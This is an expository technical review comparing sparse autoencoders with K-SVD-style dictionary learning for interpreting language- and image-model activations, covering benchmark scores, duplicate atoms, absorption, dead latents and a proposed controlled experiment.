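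Valentin and colleagues also built a Matryoshka version. It divides the 4,096 atoms into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, and gives each group an equal share of the $k$ coefficients. The first group fits the data, and each later group fits the residual left by the groups before it. This improved the scores for autointerpretability and absorption but slightly worsened those for loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. Matryoshka training changes autoencoders' scores in much the same way, which suggests that these scores depend more on the objective than on the optimiser.

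### Image embeddings with the same coding step

The language-model comparison changes the dictionary and the encoder together. For the image models DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B, Valentin and colleagues discarded the TopK autoencoder's encoder and computed both sets of codes by matching pursuit. The dictionaries had 4,096 atoms and came from about 1.3 million images. At $k=32$, the scores were:

| Model | Metric | Autoencoder | DB-KSVD |
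|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, 768 dimensions | Variance explained | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| | Sparse probing | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| | Autointerpretability | 0.797 | 0.802 |
| DINOv2-S, 384 dimensions | Variance explained | 0.812 | 0.875 |
| | Sparse probing | 0.915 | 0.851 |
| | Autointerpretability | 0.723 | 0.817 |

The difference in reconstruction looks larger when measured by unexplained variance. On DINOv2-B, DB-KSVD leaves 11% less variance unexplained than the autoencoder. On DINOv2-S, it leaves a third less, and at $k=64$ it leaves less than half as much.

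Some of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. DB-KSVD trained its atoms for matching pursuit, while the autoencoder trained its atoms for a different encoder. DB-KSVD also allows negative coefficients, and about half of its coefficients were negative, compared with about 5% for the autoencoder's dictionary. An autoencoder needs two latents to represent a direction that varies both ways, so in the extreme case 4,096 atoms with signed coefficients can replace 8,192 latents.

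The autoencoder's lead in sparse probing is largest when the classifier for each image class may use only one latent. With five latents, the gap on DINOv2-B almost vanishes (0.972 against 0.969). Valentin and colleagues conclude that autoencoder latents isolate single concepts better. The signs of the coefficients may also contribute to the lead. The test picks the latents whose average activation is highest for a class relative to the other classes. If this ranking keeps the sign, it misses atoms that mark a class with a strongly negative coefficient, and DB-KSVD has many more such atoms.

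### Are both methods near the limit?

Valentin and colleagues cautiously suggest that if two such different methods score about the same, both may be close to the best possible result. Their own results give reasons to doubt this.

On DINOv2-S, the K-SVD dictionary left a third less reconstruction error than the sparse autoencoder's dictionary when both used the same coding step. The autoencoder's dictionary was therefore far from optimal, at least for reconstruction with that coding step.

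The metrics may also be too coarse to detect a bad dictionary. The DB-KSVD dictionary with 4,096 atoms contained many nearly identical atoms (see the next part), yet it was competitive on five of the six SAEBench metrics. On DINOv2-B, DB-KSVD's autointerpretability score stayed between 0.802 and 0.804 whether $k$ was 16, 32 or 64. Valentin and colleagues found very similar explanations each time, for the same dominant visual features. The score covers only the 100 atoms with the highest variance, so a fault among the other 3,996 would not affect it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEBench scores also vary considerably between runs, which makes small differences hard to detect.

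Even with perfect metrics, two methods could give similar results because they share a fault. Both are designed to reconstruct each activation from a few atoms, and absorption can help them do that. Alternating updates and gradient descent can also both leave an atom merged if there is no spare atom in the right place. The SAEBench results are therefore good evidence that neither optimiser has a large practical advantage at these sizes, but poor evidence about how far both are from the best dictionary.

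### Nearly identical atoms

For each atom, Valentin and colleagues computed the largest inner product with any other atom. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD's dictionaries were more coherent than those of the autoencoders, especially at small $k$. The histogram of these inner products had a spike close to 1, so many atoms had an almost exact copy.

Mudide and colleagues found essentially no atoms with a neighbour above 0.9 in TopK autoencoders with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2. In their Switch autoencoders, between 5% and 10% of atoms had such a neighbour. A Switch autoencoder divides its latents among several smaller autoencoders and uses only one of them per input, so a feature that appears in many kinds of text needs a copy in each of the smaller autoencoders. DB-KSVD has no such division, so its copies probably waste capacity.

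The original K-SVD replaces one of two atoms that become too similar. Valentin and colleagues describe no such step. The documentation of the public code, RomeoV's *KSVD.jl*, lists several options for coding and updating but none for replacement, though the code could still contain an undocumented rule. Classical theory suggests that duplicates would appear without replacement, but this explanation is an inference, because nobody has published a run of DB-KSVD with replacement added.

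The copies persist in K-SVD for a slightly different reason than in ITKrM, where thresholding often selects both at once. Matching pursuit selects one copy and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a residual orthogonal to both, so it doesn't select the other copy for that signal. If no signal uses a copy, K-SVD has no data to update it with. If the two atoms differ slightly, each signal uses the closer one, and the atoms divide the signals between them as two k-means centres divide a cluster.

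The absence of the spike with 16,384 atoms is harder to explain, because more spare atoms should make duplicates more likely, as they do in k-means. The parallel updates may create the copies. When DB-KSVD updates two atoms at the same time, each update uses the old version of the other atom. If the same signals use both atoms and their reconstructions lack the same direction, both atoms can turn towards it. In a sequential update, the first atom would already represent that direction when the second was updated. With 128 simultaneous updates, two given atoms are updated together 3.1% of the time in a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, but only 0.8% of the time in one of 16,384.

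Running DB-KSVD with a single worker could test this explanation. Valentin and colleagues report that simultaneous updates hardly slow convergence, but they don't report how these updates affect coherence. The explanation also doesn't account for the dictionaries being more coherent at small $k$.

When the dictionary had 4,096 atoms, Matryoshka grouping greatly reduced its coherence. This makes sense because each group fits what the earlier groups left over, so a copy of an earlier atom would have little to fit. Valentin and colleagues suspect that the lower coherence explains the better autointerpretability, but the grouping also changes which concepts the atoms represent. With 16,384 atoms, there were few duplicates to remove, and autointerpretability did not improve significantly.

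### What the encoder costs

If the autoencoder's dictionary is worse in some respects, its simple encoder may be the reason. O'Neill and colleagues proved that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions. Their argument is short. Let $W_{ij}$ be the pre-activation of latent $j$ when only feature $i$ is present, with strength 1. (This version leaves out the biases.)

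1. Latent $i$ must output the correct strength, so $W_{ii}=1$.
2. When features $i$ and $j$ are both present with strength 1, latent $i$ has a pre-activation of $1+W_{ji}$, because the encoder is linear up to this point. The correct output is still 1, so $W_{ji}=0$.
3. The same holds for every pair, so $W$ is the identity matrix, whose rank equals the number of features.
4. But the encoder sees only the activation, so the rank of $W$ cannot exceed the number of dimensions, which is smaller.

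This argument does not apply to matching pursuit, because it recomputes the residual after each choice, or to an encoder with several layers. A one-layer encoder can still do well on most inputs, and earlier theorems guarantee this for random codes if training starts close enough to the true dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* adds that, in practice, the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

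O'Neill and colleagues measured the loss on synthetic data built from 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with three active per signal. When the methods were given the true dictionary, optimising each code separately gave the best results, and an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary one. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, iterative sparse coding beat the autoencoder by over 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the atoms. Optimising the codes for the autoencoder's finished dictionary helped little. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same on larger problems. A weak encoder therefore seems to harm results mostly during training, when its errors affect which atoms are learned.

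O'Neill and colleagues also ran scikit-learn's dictionary learning, which alternates between computing L1-penalised codes and updating the atoms, on the same kind of data. It recovered the atoms better than either their autoencoder or their own sparse coding. This is direct evidence for the classical approach, but only on a very small problem and against a basic autoencoder. On a problem of the same size, Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoder came much closer to the true atoms than their ReLU autoencoder did, so the activation function may matter as much as the choice between classical dictionary learning and an autoencoder.

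O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 activations with three encoders. The last column shows how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written explanation. They don't state how long a latent had to stay inactive to count as dead.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (ordinary autoencoder) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
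| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had the lowest error and by far the most interpretable latents, but twice as many of its latents were dead. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder would find features the language model doesn't use. This result is evidence against that, though an interpretable latent isn't necessarily one the model uses.

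The iterative method is harder to judge. Its codes were never exactly zero, so no latent could count as dead, and the figure of 18.6 active latents excludes values below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised this method for an experiment of this size.

### Autoencoders that use matching pursuit

An autoencoder can also use K-SVD's coding step and still learn its atoms by gradient descent. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced such a model, MP-SAE, which has no separate encoder weights. It runs matching pursuit for a set number of steps, and training backpropagates through every step to update the atoms.

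MP-SAE reconstructed the data better than existing autoencoders in every published comparison. On four image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, it explained more variance at the same sparsity. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same for images of handwritten digits. With ten active atoms, MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the ordinary autoencoders levelled off.

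These dictionaries were also more coherent, similar to the result for DB-KSVD. Costa and colleagues measured this with the Babel function, the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and $r$ others, which equals the coherence when $r=1$. MP-SAE had higher values over the whole dictionary but lower values among the atoms it selected for any one image. This is expected because once matching pursuit has used an atom, similar atoms have little left to fit. High coherence is therefore less harmful with this coding step than with a one-pass encoder, which may activate several similar latents together.

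The evidence on absorption is conflicting. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested autoencoders on a planted tree of 20 concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parent concepts into their children. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided this but gave sibling concepts directions that pointed partly away from each other. MP-SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the siblings as long as the siblings' directions did not overlap too much.

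The result was the opposite on a language model. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. The MP-SAEs reconstructed better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with the same number of active latents, but they did worse on sparse probing and had much more absorption. Chanin trained only a few models and calls the analysis not rigorous, but the sparse probing results agree with the planted benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where MP-SAEs reconstructed best but recovered the true atoms poorly.

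The example with a parent $p$ and a child $c$ shows why matching pursuit might make absorption easier. The input $p+c$ has an inner product of 1.41 with the absorbing atom $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and 1 with the parent's atom. Matching pursuit therefore selects the absorbing atom first, which leaves a residual of zero, so it never selects the parent's atom. A one-pass encoder, by contrast, has to learn to keep the parent's latent at zero on this input.

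DB-KSVD also uses matching pursuit, yet it had unusually little absorption with 16,384 atoms. It may have seen too little data to learn the specific atoms that cause absorption. Learning an atom for the word "short" requires many occurrences of that word, and each batch has only 65,536 tokens. If that is the reason, absorption should increase with larger batches. The negative coefficients could also affect the score.

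### Dead latents under a different coding step

Chanin found no dead latents in any of the MP-SAEs, although training used no auxiliary loss. Costa and colleagues also found that MP-SAE used its atoms about equally often, while TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders used some often and others rarely. Matching pursuit can select a neglected atom at any step, and it has no encoder bias that could keep the atom inactive. This doesn't guarantee in general that unused atoms will recover, since Irofti found that, on small sets of image patches, K-SVD never selected an atom again once it had fallen out of use.

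Matching pursuit could select the atoms of latents that died in an ordinary autoencoder, because it does not use the encoder that made those latents inactive. In the DINOv2 comparison, all the autoencoder's atoms were available to matching pursuit, but Valentin and colleagues do not report how many latents were dead or whether matching pursuit used the dead latents' atoms.

If the dead latents' atoms are still random, we can roughly estimate how much error they would remove. The best of 1,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions typically has an absolute inner product of about 0.12 with a residual of unit length, so selecting it removes about 1.5% of the squared error. The autoencoder's dictionary for DINOv2-B leaves 20.6% of the variance after 32 steps, an average reduction of 4.8% of the remaining error per step. The early steps remove more than this and the last ones less. Live atoms would therefore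 be selected over random ones at first, but random atoms might be selected in some of the last steps, where they would fit only the error left by earlier atoms.

Matching pursuit would select an atom early if the atom had reached a useful direction before its latent died. Recording the step at which the algorithm selects each dead latent's atom would therefore separate useful atoms with a faulty encoder from atoms that never learned anything. No published study seems to have done this.

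### Combining the two methods

A few studies partly combine the two methods. O'Neill and colleagues kept the autoencoder's atoms and changed only the codes. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) turns a K-SVD replacement rule into a complete training method by building the dictionary from the activations that matching pursuit represents worst with the atoms chosen so far. This takes about 1% of the time and data that an autoencoder needs, and it worked on a 405-billion-parameter language model using one consumer graphics card. Reconstruction was usually worse than with autoencoders, presumably because the atoms are whole activations, which mix features.

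No published work seems to initialize K-SVD with a trained autoencoder's atoms, or the reverse. Chanin mentions a hybrid of MP-SAE and an ordinary autoencoder, but only as an idea for future work.

It would be easy to start DB-KSVD from an autoencoder's atoms. If it ended with a much lower error than from a random start, the autoencoder's training would have reached a region that K-SVD misses by itself. If both starts gave the same error, the starting point would matter little. If DB-KSVD reduced the error from its initial value with the autoencoder's atoms, that would not by itself show that the autoencoder was at a bad optimum, because its atoms had adapted to a different encoder. Starting an autoencoder from K-SVD's atoms would require splitting each atom that has coefficients of both signs into two latents.

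### A fair comparison

The methods differ in how they compute codes and in how they update atoms, and the usual comparison changes both at once:

| Coding step | Atoms updated by gradient descent | Atoms updated in alternation with the codes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | TopK autoencoder | ITKrM |
| Matching pursuit | MP-SAE | DB-KSVD |

Comparing MP-SAE with DB-KSVD would isolate the effect of the optimiser if both used the same centred activations, number of atoms, $k$ and rule about negative coefficients. Each should run with and without atom replacement, from at least five random starts. The results to report are the error on new data and the numbers of unused and duplicate atoms.

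If DB-KSVD reached a lower error than MP-SAE by more than the spread between random starts, gradient descent would have stopped at a worse solution than was available. If replacing duplicate and unused atoms lowered the error of both methods, leaving those atoms in place would have been increasing it. The experiment would also need a version with planted atoms, because two methods with the same error on real activations could be missing the same features.

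Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The DINOv2 experiment comes closest, since it used the same data and the same coding step to evaluate both methods. However, the autoencoder was trained with a different coding step, and neither method was run with atom replacement. Valentin and colleagues also report only one figure per setting, with no spread across seeds.

The comparison requires 20 runs, because each of the two methods is run with and without replacement from five starts. DB-KSVD takes about 8 minutes per run at $k=20$. Chanin's fastest MP-SAE took roughly 8 hours for 300 million tokens, or about 4 minutes per 2.6 million. Even if gradient descent needed ten times as much data as DB-KSVD, all 20 runs would take less than a day, so compute time is not the obstacle.
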